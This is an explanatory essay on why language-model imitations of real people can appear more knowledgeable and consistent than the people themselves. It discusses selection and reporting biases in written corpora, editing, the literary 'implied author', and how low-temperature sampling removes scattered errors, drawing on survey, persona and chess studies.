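# Why language models' imitations of people can seem more coherent and knowledgeable than the people themselves

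## What is being compared when an imitation looks better than the person?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because it learns from the writing of many people, it can also imitate the writing of one of them, which researchers and companies have found useful. Social scientists, for example, use models to guess how particular people would answer a survey. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) discusses hypothetical uses such as an assistant that answers email as its owner would and a chat window where grandchildren could ask a dead relative for advice. The simulated relative can seem sharper than the real one was, with fewer mistakes, more consistent views and more knowledge. Whether it really is better in these ways depends on what it is compared with.

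The original is the real person, and the imitation (or simulated person) is the character the model produces when it speaks as the original. The corpus is the text used to build the imitation.

### How a model comes to speak as someone

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the model Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

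The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text written by many people. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a model needs some internal model of Obama, and to continue a forum thread well, it needs one of each participant's goals and writing style. So models acquire the ability to imitate people during pretraining.

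Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful, well-behaved assistant. Developers reinforce accurate and thoughtful responses and suppress inaccurate or harmful ones. Most imitations run on post-trained models, so a request to speak as Uncle Harold goes to a system that strongly tends to be right and nice.

One setting matters as well. Temperature controls how often the model gives its most probable answer. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1 it produces them in those proportions. At 0.5 the proportions become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and near zero the first answer comes out every time. (Some recent models take the dial away: the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for connecting to models, notes that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default.)

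### Four ways to build an imitation

The simplest method is a prompt, meaning the text a user gives the model, that contains a name or a short profile. This can work tolerably for a famous person, because pretraining will have included text by and about them. For anyone else, the model has little to go on beyond the type of person described. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested such imitations in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had 1,052 American adults answer the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances, and then asked a model (Claude Opus 5.5, in the current version of the study) to answer as each of them. Given only demographic facts such as age, race and politics, the model matched 60.4 percent of a person's answers. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3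 percent. The model did no better with a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, matching 59.7 percent. The demographic imitations agreed with the person 61 percent of the time, but with a simulation that had no information about the person 75 percent of the time.

A longer prompt can include the person's own answers. Park and colleagues ran two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words each, and put the transcripts in the prompt. Accuracy rose to 69.4 percent, and to 72.8 percent when the prompt also included the person's answers to other survey questions. An imitation of one specific person from detailed data like this is often called a digital twin. The model still relies heavily on general knowledge. The interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four more. For instance, if a participant mentions being enrolled in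 school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss. For the remaining half of the questions, the model presumably had to go by what similar people usually think. The person's way of talking hardly mattered, since bullet-point summaries of the interviews did nearly as well as the transcripts (68.7 percent).

When the corpus is too big to paste into the prompt, builders use retrieval, in which software searches the person's documents for passages related to the current conversation and adds those to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues did this for their paper's lead author, whose archive held 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, of which he had sent 38.9 percent. For each reply, the system fetched the 50 most relevant chunks and added an autobiography, personality scores and notes on his writing style. Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the reply. Retrieval gives the model things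 the person actually said, in context. When the search finds nothing useful, the model has to guess, and a reader cannot easily tell which parts of the reply are guesses.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue training an existing model on a small corpus, such as one author's works. GPT-3, for example, already had general knowledge when researchers trained it further on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings (*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities*, 2023). The model seems to learn mostly style from this further training. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried fine-tuning and retrieval on over 72,000 private messages that one volunteer had accumulated over ten years, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model replied in the volunteer's clipped style that it was into mysteries and sci-fi. The retrieval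 version named *The Lord of the Rings*, but sounded less like a particular person. In general, fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences, and combining them worked better than either alone. One volunteer and one small model are thin evidence for a general rule, though the split makes sense. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations also leaves intact most of what the model learned in pretraining, including much that the person being imitated never knew.

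### What "better" could mean

"Seems better" bundles together at least five claims, and each needs its own test.

- The imitation makes fewer errors. To check, put the same questions to both, keep to matters the original does know about, and mark the answers.
- It has wider knowledge, so that it answers correctly where the original would be stuck. This needs questions that the original demonstrably cannot answer.
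- Its answers agree with each other. Here nobody needs to know which answers are right, only whether an opinion on one subject fits the opinions on the next.
- It is stable over time. Ask again in two weeks and count the answers that changed. People change quite a few: the participants of Park and colleagues repeated 79.5 percent of their own survey answers. An imitation that repeated 95 percent would be steadier than they are, and less like them.
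- It has better manners, in the sense of being more patient, tactful or cautious. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, built a neat test for this with characters from books and scripts. At each decision in a story they compared what the character did with what the same model did once they had removed the character description. On three choices in four the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two diverged, the model held back and the character would have pressed on.

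A single imitation can be good at one of these and bad at another. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six abilities. The models did comparatively well at keeping a person's opinions consistent and poorly at recalling what the person had said before. In a short conversation, an imitation with consistent opinions could easily seem coherent despite its poor recall.

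*TwinVoice* measures likeness, as most studies of imitation do, and a likeness score doesn't show whether the imitation's mismatches make it better or worse than the person. If the person thinks that the First World War began in 1915 and the imitation says 1914, the imitation loses a point for likeness even though its answer is correct. A study that reports 70 percent accuracy in matching a person could be describing an imitation that is less intelligent than the person, more intelligent, or just different.

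### Text, behaviour and ratings

The person's published text is the easiest thing to compare an imitation with, because it is already available. The comparison is slightly circular, though, if the imitation was made from the same text. A person's columns or books are also much tidier than the person.

Live behaviour is what people do when somebody asks them a question or puts money in front of them. It is harder to collect and does not follow from what people say about themselves. Park and colleagues had their participants play economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, imitations from demographic facts alone missed the person's choice by 0.27 on average, and those with the full interview and survey answers missed by 0.29. Assigning everyone the average choice would have missed by 0.28. So two hours of people explaining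 who they are, which had helped so much with the survey, did nothing here. (The participants themselves, playing again two weeks later, missed their own first choices by 0.21.)

That last number makes it unclear what a perfect imitation would do, because the person would not give the same answer twice. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that, over long periods, an imitation should aim to match the whole spread of a person's possible responses. On this view, an imitation that always gives the person's most likely answer is a bad one, even though each answer, taken alone, is the best available guess.

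The remaining measure is what observers think, which depends heavily on who they are. Guo and colleagues showed the volunteer's real replies, mixed in with the models' replies, to five strangers who had read a basic profile and to seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The strangers ranked one of the imitations above the real replies, while the friends ranked the real replies first. *IMPersona* (2025) also used judges who knew the person, in three-minute conversations. But even friends can misidentify each other. Before testing their system, Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play a game in which one tried to pass for another in a text chat. The third friend identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would give.

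Brunet proposes a measure of how well judges can tell an imitation from the original. To calculate it, you double the share of times they correctly pick the original, subtract one, and drop any minus sign. Judges who are right half the time score 0, which means they cannot distinguish the two. Judges who are right 80 percent of the time score 0.6, and so do judges who are right 20 percent of the time. Judges in the last group can also tell the two apart, but they usually mistake the imitation for the original, which is what happens when an imitation is "more convincing" than the person.

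An invented example shows how the result can depend on whether an imitation is compared with a person's writing or with her conversation. Margaret is a retired engineer who writes a newspaper column about bridges, and someone fine-tunes a model on 300 of her columns. A tester asks Margaret and the model ten factual questions about things she has written about. The model answers all ten correctly. Her columns also have all ten right, because she looks things up and an editor checks her work. On the telephone, Margaret gets seven right, muddling two dates and crediting a viaduct to the wrong man. When asked about the old footbridge in her town, the model says throughout the conversation that it must be saved, as her columns do. Margaret says so too, but ten minutes later she grumbles that it should have been pulled down in the eighties.

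The imitation matches Margaret's columns perfectly, but it matches only seven in ten of the answers she gives on the telephone and entirely misses her ambivalence about the footbridge. When ten regular readers see both transcripts without names and say which one is Margaret, eight pick the imitation, because they know her only through the columns. Her brother would probably have picked the real one, since he has heard her get dates wrong for sixty years.

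### Idealisation and caricature

The imitation of Margaret is idealised because the process that built it removed her faults. An imitation can also go wrong by exaggerating her typical traits, which makes it a caricature. People tend to confuse idealisation with caricature because both produce a character who is more consistent than the original.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define caricature precisely enough to measure it. A caricature must individuate, meaning that its text can be told apart from a default person's, and it must exaggerate what sets the character apart. They asked GPT-4 to write as members of various groups (a conservative, a nonbinary person, an 80-year-old) on various topics, 100 times for each combination. They also had it write on each topic as just "a person", and as each character with no topic given. An answer scores near 0 if it resembles the default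 person's text on the topic, and near 1 if it resembles the character's text with no topic given. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and political, nonbinary and several ethnic minority characters were caricatured more than men and women were. These figures describe groups and do not carry over to named individuals, but the method could be applied to an individual by collecting a model's imitation of the person on a topic, its text as a default person on the same topic, and its imitation of the person with no topic given.

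Cheng and colleagues also warn against judging a simulation by how believable it seems, since people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. Similarly, readers who know a writer only through a few favourite themes could well be quicker to believe a stereotyped imitation of that writer.

Idealisation makes an imitation of Margaret more like a generic competent speaker, while caricature makes it less like one. A single imitation can do both, on different traits. It could get every date right, never lose its temper, and bring up the footbridge when asked about lunch. Marking its answers would show that it gets more dates right than Margaret would, but not that it mentions the footbridge where she wouldn't. Readers who love the footbridge columns might well take that mention as proof that they were talking to Margaret.

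## Which parts of a person get written down and published?

Margaret voiced her doubts about the footbridge on the telephone, but they don't appear in the columns used to fine-tune the model. She may never have thought to write about them. She may have drafted a paragraph admitting that the bridge was an eyesore and cut it the next morning, or her editor may have cut it because the piece ran long. The paper may have printed the paragraph in 1988 and since lost that year's back issues. Or the column may still be in the archive, but the person who fine-tuned the model took only the columns on the paper's website, which start in 2004.

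Every published text in a corpus has passed through several stages: choice of topic, drafting, revision, editing, publication, survival and collection. The texts that make it through are not a fair sample of the person, and this kind of distortion is called a selection effect. Some stages also change the text itself, as when an editor corrects a date.

### Choosing a topic

People mostly write about what they know, so their published work can be far more accurate than they are in general, even if nobody corrects it.

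A hypothetical gardening columnist could be asked any of 1,000 questions about plants. She knows vegetables well and would correctly answer 95 percent of the 300 questions about them. She would correctly answer 40 percent of the other 700, which cover orchids, trees, soil chemistry and other topics. Over the years, she answers 270 of the vegetable questions and 35 of the others in her columns.

| | Questions on the list | Right if someone asks her | Questions her columns answer | Right in print |
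|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 300 | 285 | 270 | 256.5 |
| Everything else | 700 | 280 | 35 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 565 (56.5%) | 305 | 270.5 (88.7%) |

She doesn't answer any single question better in print than in person. The whole difference between 56.5 and 88.7 arises because vegetables make up 30 percent of the list but 89 percent of what she has published.

So her choice of topics does not, by itself, make an imitation more accurate than she is on the questions she has written about. She would also get 88.7 percent of those 305 questions right in person. She would get only about 42 percent of the other 695 right. A reader who knows her from the columns will expect her to do twice as well as that, and a model that carries the columns' accuracy over to new questions will predict the same. For an imitation to beat her on vegetables as well, the columns need corrections. If she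 and her editor looked things up and corrected half the errors, the columns' accuracy would rise to 94.3 percent.

The numbers are made up, and the size of the gap depends on how closely a writer keeps to what she knows, which researchers have also varied in an experiment. A columnist who has to fill a page every week will eventually write about subjects she knows less well, such as orchids. In *Contre Sainte-Beuve* (1971 edition), Marcel Proust says that writing a newspaper article every week for ten years forced the nineteenth-century critic Sainte-Beuve to produce many ideas that might otherwise never have come out.

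### What silence hides

A model could learn that the columnist is weak on orchids if she had written a column saying so, but few people publish lists of what they don't know. The corpus contains nothing by her on most of her weak subjects. It also contains nothing by her on the fact that watering cans have spouts, which she does know, so the absence of a subject from her writing doesn't show that she is ignorant of it.

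*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses "reporting bias" to mean the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A program that extracts general claims from text produced the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

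Gordon and Van Durme explain that people try to tell each other things that are informative and interesting, so they leave out whatever the listener already expects and whatever is too trivial to matter. Anyone who treats the resulting text as a representative picture of the world will draw wrong conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story about Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, which once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in the database were famous.

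This reasoning about facts in the world also applies well to what authors know. Everyone is ignorant of most subjects, so a person has little reason to write that she knows nothing about orchids, just as she has little reason to write that she has a spleen. People often say "I don't know" in conversation because someone has asked them a question. Writers usually choose their own questions, so they have less occasion to say it.

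Reporting bias can also make people look worse than they are. People write about lateness and murder out of proportion to how often they happen. Someone who keeps a diary only when she is miserable will leave behind writing that is gloomier than she was.

Language models can fill in some of what people leave unsaid. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that the models of that time gave better estimates for common but seldom mentioned things than their training text would suggest, though they overestimated very rare ones. This ability to generalise is useful for facts such as people having spleens. It is probably harmful when a model imitates the columnist who never writes about orchids, because plenty of other gardening writers have explained orchids correctly, and a model that fills the gap from their work will give her knowledge she lacks.

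### Drafting and revision

Once a person has picked a subject, drafting removes the hesitations of speech. In ordinary conversation, 5 to 10 percent of words come with a disfluency, such as an "um", a repetition or a false start, according to studies collected in *To errr is human* (Shriberg, 2001). The rate falls below 1 percent when people give constrained commands to a computer, so it depends heavily on the situation as well as the speaker.

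Listeners can tell from these stumbles roughly where a speaker is struggling. In *Disfluency rates in conversation*, Bortfeld, Leon and colleagues (2001) studied pairs of people in which one had to describe pictures so that the other could pick them out. People were more disfluent when they were the one describing, and when the pictures were abstract shapes instead of photographs of children. Both findings fit the idea that people stumble more when a sentence is hard to plan. Readers don't get this information, because a sentence that took the writer forty minutes looks the same in print as one that took ten seconds.

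Recording people's speech only partly solves this. Language Log, a blog by linguists, points out that transcribers tend to drop disfluencies because listeners forget them almost at once and transcripts read better without them. An imitation built from interviews may therefore still be based on speech that a transcriber has tidied.

Revision can remove parts of a writer's personality as well as mistakes. The critic Wayne Booth once asked the novelist Saul Bellow what he was doing when he spent four hours a day revising a novel. Bellow said he was "wiping out those parts of my self that I don't like". Booth, who recounts this in *Resurrection of the Implied Author* (2005), thinks that almost everyone does the same when they have time to revise. He adds that scholars who studied Bellow's manuscripts found that he chose a few hundred pages out of thousands. Writers probably also cut half-formed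 views and things they wrote in anger. Bellow's remark is only one novelist's account, however, and Booth also says that the selves people create are sometimes worse than the ones they live with.

### Editors and reviewers

Editing by other people is easier to measure because the submitted and published texts often both exist. Most measurements come from scientific journals, where other researchers review a paper before the editor accepts it.

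Peer review leads researchers to admit more of their studies' limitations. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (2019) compared 446 reports of medical trials before and after review, using software to count the sentences that acknowledged a limitation. The average rose from 2.48 to 3.87 per report. Of the 202 manuscripts that had no such sentences before review, 63 had at least one when published. A model trained on the published papers would pick up candour that the researchers showed only after someone asked for it. But these admissions concern weaknesses in a particular trial, so the model would still learn nothing about subjects on which the researchers never wrote.

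Reviewers also get authors to report more of what they did. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020) describes a small experiment with 24 manuscripts. Ordinary review raised the average completeness score from 4.85 to 5.68 out of 8. With an extra editorial check, the average rose from 4.35 to 7.01. An imitation based on the published papers would include these improvements as if they were the author's own.

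Findings sometimes change between versions of a paper. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (2020) examined 139 studies that existed in more than one version, either as successive preprints (papers posted online before review) or as a preprint and a journal article. The results changed between versions in 30 percent of the studies, and the conclusion in the abstract changed in 24 percent. Not all of these changes corrected mistakes, because in a third of the cases where results changed, the number of people in the study had changed too. But if a builder collects only the final articles, the imitated researcher will seem to have been right the first time.

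*Does peer review improve the statistical content of manuscripts?* (2022) examined 11,243 manuscripts that went out for review, of which editors rejected 50.7 percent after the first round. Other journals presumably published some of these, so rejection is more likely to delay a paper or move it elsewhere than to keep it unpublished. Among the manuscripts that weren't rejected, about twice as many gained statistical terms during review as lost them, although a count of terms is weak evidence of whether the statistics improved.

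A newspaper column gets much less scrutiny than a medical trial, and a blog post may get none. These studies also did not count factual errors, so they give no real figure for the share of mistakes that Margaret's editor catches.

### What survives and what the builder collects

People never publish most of their private opinions, and some of what they write for publication is later lost. After the poet Sylvia Plath died, her husband Ted Hughes published a collection of her work and, according to Booth, removed some of the contradictions. Several advisers had told him that readers would find such violent and conflicting feelings hard to take. Some of Hughes's own writing is missing too, because Plath, furious about his affair, once tore up everything he was working on that winter. Private writing can also be published later, as Plath's journals were, and Booth found a very different woman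 in them from the one he admired in the poems.

Then the builder decides what to use. *Project Hyperion Part I* describes a 2026 attempt to find out how much of a person can be recovered from text. The blogger philosophybear gathered the work of 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880, aiming for twelve books each from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books. That rule favours people who finished many books that volunteers later thought worth digitising. It leaves out anyone who wrote only one book, and it brings in very little autobiography.

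An imitation can also be built from private messages, as Wellyanto and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did. No editor had seen these messages, and nobody wrote them for publication. They should contain more of a person's bad days and private opinions than published writing does, though people still choose what to tell their friends.

### The author in the books

Literary critics argued about the difference between writers and their books long before language models existed. Sainte-Beuve held that to judge a book you should find out everything about its author, including his religion, his finances and how he behaved with women. He questioned people who had known the novelist Stendhal and concluded that Stendhal's novels were detestable. Proust replied that a book is the product of a different self from the one we show in our habits, in company and in our vices. He thought Stendhal's friends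 had no advantage in judging the novels, because knowing him socially made it harder to see the self that wrote them.

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction*, Booth (1961) gave the name "implied author" to the person a reader infers from all the choices in a work, including its plot, sympathies and style. Booth calls the implied author "an ideal, literary, created version of the real man". One writer can have several implied authors. The Henry Fielding implied by *Amelia* is solemn and full of moral reflections, and nobody who had read only that novel would guess at the jaunty author of *Tom Jones*. Booth later used the term "career author" for what a writer's books have in common, according to the encyclopedia entry *Implied Author* (2013). A model fine-tuned on someone's complete works is probably closer to a career author than to the person who wrote them.

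Booth and Proust both separate the writer from the person, but they disagree about which is the real one. Booth thinks the implied author is usually a mask, and often a great improvement on the person. The speaker of Robert Frost's poem "A Time to Talk" puts down his hoe to chat with a passing friend, whereas Frost's first major biographer described a vindictive man and a dreadful husband, though later biographers have been kinder. Proust thinks the self that writes in solitude is deeper, and that conversation and letters come from a much more superficial one. On his view, an imitation built from a novelist's books might be truer to her than one built from her messages. This is plausible for character and sensibility, but not for facts about dates and viaducts, which a person either knows or doesn't. Proust would also have made an exception for Margaret. He thought journalism was less personal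 than other writing because journalists weigh every word against the approval of imagined readers.

Critics have objected that the implied author is partly the reader's invention and that nobody has shown how to identify one reliably. The implied author is also not always tidier or nicer than the real one. *Implied Author* gives the example of Tolstoy, whose late works are more extreme than he was, since he was much less sure of many of his ideas than they suggest. Dostoevsky's late novels, by contrast, show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely in his journalism. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, the implied author seems to split in two, with one defending God and the other quietly undermining the defence. A corpus with both the novels and the journalism would contain plenty of contradiction, however carefully Dostoevsky revised each page.

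### How much gets through anyway

*Facebook Profiles Reflect Actual Personality, Not Self-Idealization* (Back et al., 2010) tested whether people present an ideal self in their social media profiles. The 236 participants were aged 17 to 22 and lived in the United States or Germany. They filled in questionnaires about their actual personality and described the person they would ideally like to be. Four friends of each American participant also filled in the personality questionnaires about them. Nine or ten students then looked at each profile and rated its owner.

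The students' ratings followed actual personality. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the correlation was 0.41 for openness and 0.39 for extraversion. After the researchers controlled for actual personality, people's ideal selves predicted almost nothing about the ratings. Back and colleagues suggest that friends keep people honest, because they can see the profile and write on it. The study is good evidence that not all self-presentation is idealised, but weaker evidence that a profile shows what someone is like, because even a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained. For neuroticism, the trait closest to having bad days, the correlation was only 0.13, though strangers also find neuroticism hard to judge face to face. The study also did not cover what people know, and friends would have less reason to keep them honest about that.

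*Project Hyperion* tested whether personality shows in prose that has been through every stage from drafting to collection. The blogger Philosophybear took 15 random passages from each book and ran them through two programs that turn text into lists of numbers, one capturing mostly style and the other mostly meaning. The style program, LUAR, was designed to identify authors. Given new writing by one of 100,000 Reddit users, it includes the right user in its top eight guesses 65 percent of the time. Philosophybear then used the numbers to predict each author's personality, testing the predictions only on authors left out of the fitting. For the typical sub-trait, the predictions accounted for about 42 percent of the variation between authors, after a correction for noise that Philosophybear later judged too generous.

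A bigger difficulty is that the writers were dead and couldn't fill in questionnaires, so their personality scores came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the books and may have rated them partly by their prose. The blogger suspected this for emotionality, where the predictions accounted for an implausible 68 percent of the variation. When Claude had to give reasons before rating emotionality, it often referred to the writing, and the predictions then accounted for almost a quarter less of the variation. In Booth's terms, the predictions probably succeeded partly because the scores also described the implied author. Claude also rated the novelist Eden Phillpotts slightly above average for honesty and humility, although he allegedly abused his daughter. The blogger guesses that this came to light too late to change what biographers had written about him.

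The same approach did worse on unpolished text. It recovered little about Reddit users' personalities from their comments, which had no editor and often seem to be first drafts. The blogger had only about 2,500 words per user, compared with nearly 20,000 for each Victorian, and half the comments were 21 words or shorter. The personality labels were also poor, because users had assigned their own types. Informal writing may well contain more of a person's lapses, but learning much about anyone from it takes a lot of text.

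Reddit users did reveal their political allegiances in posts outside political forums. The blogger compared people who post in a forum about socialism with people who post in one for casual conversation, after removing everything they had written in political forums. Given one person from each group, the classifier would still rank them correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did nearly as well (85 percent) with people who post in a forum about obsessive-compulsive disorder. So an opinion can sometimes be detected in a corpus even when the person doesn't state it, although some of the signal must come from traits such as age and education, and some political remarks may have slipped through. Other facts were barely detectable. With Australian forums removed, the classifier scored only 54 percent at distinguishing people who post about Sydney from people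 who post about Melbourne.

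## Why can a model trained on someone's work make fewer mistakes than they do?

Editors and a writer's own choice of topics keep many mistakes out of print, but plenty still get through. A model trained on the printed work learns to predict those mistakes too, yet under some conditions it goes wrong much less often than the work does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out these conditions in *Transcendence* and tested them on chess.

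### Why faithful copying gives no advantage

The theory treats each author as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Each answer earns a reward, say 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and an author's score is the average reward over a set of test questions. The theory assumes that the model has unlimited data to learn from and that every author is equally likely to have answered any given question. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as the model scoring higher on the test than the best author it learned from. If there is only one author, the model has to outscore that author.

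Their Proposition 1 is that a model that has learned its data perfectly can't score higher than the best of its authors. Such a model gives each answer exactly as often as the authors do on average, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the highest one. If three authors get 80, 60 and 40 percent of the questions right, the model gets 60 percent. If there is only one author, the model's score is the same as hers.

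### How a low temperature removes random errors

That result assumes a temperature of 1. For other temperatures, the standard rule is to raise each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 1 (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling.

Suppose an author who answers the same question many times is right 60 percent of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities and samples at a temperature of 0.5 squares them, which turns 0.6 into 0.36 and each 0.1 into 0.01, and then divides each by the total, 0.40. The right answer now has a probability of 90 percent, and each wrong answer has 2.5 percent. At a temperature of 0.25 the right answer reaches 99.7 percent, and near zero the model gives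 it every time, an effect called denoising because it removes scattered errors.

Proposition 3 covers authors who sometimes pick an answer at random and otherwise answer perfectly. The author in the example would fit if she guessed half the time, because one guess in five would be right by luck, which takes her from 50 to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a low enough temperature the model will beat any such author unless she always guesses. (Their proofs use a slightly different formula for temperature, but the two formulas agree near zero.) An author who guesses 95 percent of the time gives the right answer 24 percent of the time and each wrong answer 19 percent of the time. The right answer is still her most common one, so at a temperature near zero the model always gives it. The temperature has to be very low in her case, since at 0.5 the model would be right only about 29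 percent of the time.

Real authors seldom answer the same question a hundred times. Margaret may have given the viaduct's date in only one column, and if she got it wrong there, her work contains no correct dates to outnumber the mistake. To get the date right, the model would have to rely on what she wrote about similar questions, or on what other people wrote about the viaduct.

### Habitual errors and divided opinions

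Lowering the temperature favours whatever an author says most often, whether or not it is true. If she gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the same calculation raises its probability to 90 percent. The probability of a right answer that she gives 10 percent of the time drops to 2.5 percent.

Most people make both kinds of error. Suppose an author answers 100 questions, each with five possible answers. Her favourite answer is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. She gives her favourite 60 percent of the time and each of the other four 10 percent of the time.

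| | Author right | Imitation right at temperature 0.5 | Imitation right near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions where her favourite is right | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 questions where her favourite is wrong | 10% | 2.5% | 0% |
| All 100 questions | 50% | 72.5% | 80% |

The imitation does much better than she does overall, but on the 20 questions it never gives the right answers she occasionally gives. It would do worse than her overall only if her favourite answers were right on fewer than a fifth of the questions. This matches the general condition in Proposition 2. A low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most common answers, taken together, score higher than the best author.

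When a person's opinions vary, there may be no error to remove. If an author argued for one view in 70 percent of her texts and for its rival in 30 percent, a model that learned those proportions would argue for the first view about 84 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 97 percent of the time at 0.25. Whether she was torn for years or changed her mind halfway through her career, the imitation will seem more settled than she was.

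### Answers longer than one word

These calculations treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time and applies the temperature to each choice separately. Karan and Du prove that this differs from sharpening whole answers.

Suppose an author dates a bridge "in 1887" 40 percent of the time, "around 1890" 30 percent of the time and "around 1900" 30 percent of the time. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole answers would raise "in 1887" to 47 percent. But the model picks the first word before the date, and "in" has a probability of 40 percent while "around" has 60. Squaring and rescaling those lowers "in" to 31 percent. At a temperature near zero, the model always begins with "around" and never gives the author's most common answer. An imitation can therefore lose a correct answer when several vaguer answers begin with the same word and are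 together more likely.

Karan and Du also devised a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. On problems in mathematics, programming and science, it improved base models nearly as much as, and sometimes more than, reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such methods mostly work by picking out answers that already had high probability. When they trained small models to sharpen whole answers more exactly, this worked better than ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the model was already fairly well suited to the task. That fits the table above, since sharpening helps when the model's most likely answers are good.

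Both papers cite evidence that reinforcement learning largely concentrates probability on answers the base model already gave. If that is right, post-training could have its own denoising effect, which could benefit an imitation even at a temperature of 1. This matters because some recent models don't let users lower the temperature.

### Combining several authors

Proposition 4 covers authors with different strengths. Suppose that three authors each know one of three subjects perfectly and guess at random among five possible answers on the other two. On a test that covers the subjects equally, each author gets about 47 percent (100 percent on one subject and 20 percent on the others). For each question, their pooled answers are right 47 percent of the time, and each wrong answer appears about 13 percent of the time. A model trained on these answers therefore does no better than the authors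 at a temperature of 1, but it gets 75 percent at 0.5 and everything right near zero.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, although the right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. The test also has to cover at least two of the subjects, because nobody can outscore an expert who is tested only on her own subject.

An imitation of one person can benefit from this too, because the model keeps most of what it learned from other people in pretraining. It can avoid a mistake that Margaret made once if more of the other writers on bridges got the point right, and it can use their writing to answer questions she couldn't.

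### The chess test

Chess is a good test of the theory because ratings measure players' strength fairly precisely. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available game points. Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

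Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. These two models surpassed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

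Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably well until making one disastrous move. If different players make different disastrous moves, the most common move in that position will usually be better. Even then, the model matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent.

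The third model may have failed because its sources' moves varied too little. Voting can only cancel errors that differ between voters. In positions that came up more than 100 times, Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300 and least among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that random slips roughly account for the difference between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but not for all of the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The 1500 player's remaining errors come from gaps in understanding that others at that level probably share.

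This is plausible, but three models are a small sample, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Perhaps a small model that plays without a board can't get far above a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from. Zhang and colleagues also caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

They ran a smaller test on language, in which several models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the scores there too, but nobody compared the models with the people who wrote the text.

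### Sources that write about what they know

In Proposition 1, every author is equally likely to have answered any question. Real authors choose their subjects, and this alone can let a model beat them, even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about cryptography 20 percent of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. Each would get 55 percent on a test that covers both subjects equally. If each writes equally often about both subjects, a model that faithfully imitates their combined work also gets 55 percent. But if nine-tenths of the writing on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the model is right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83 percent of the time.

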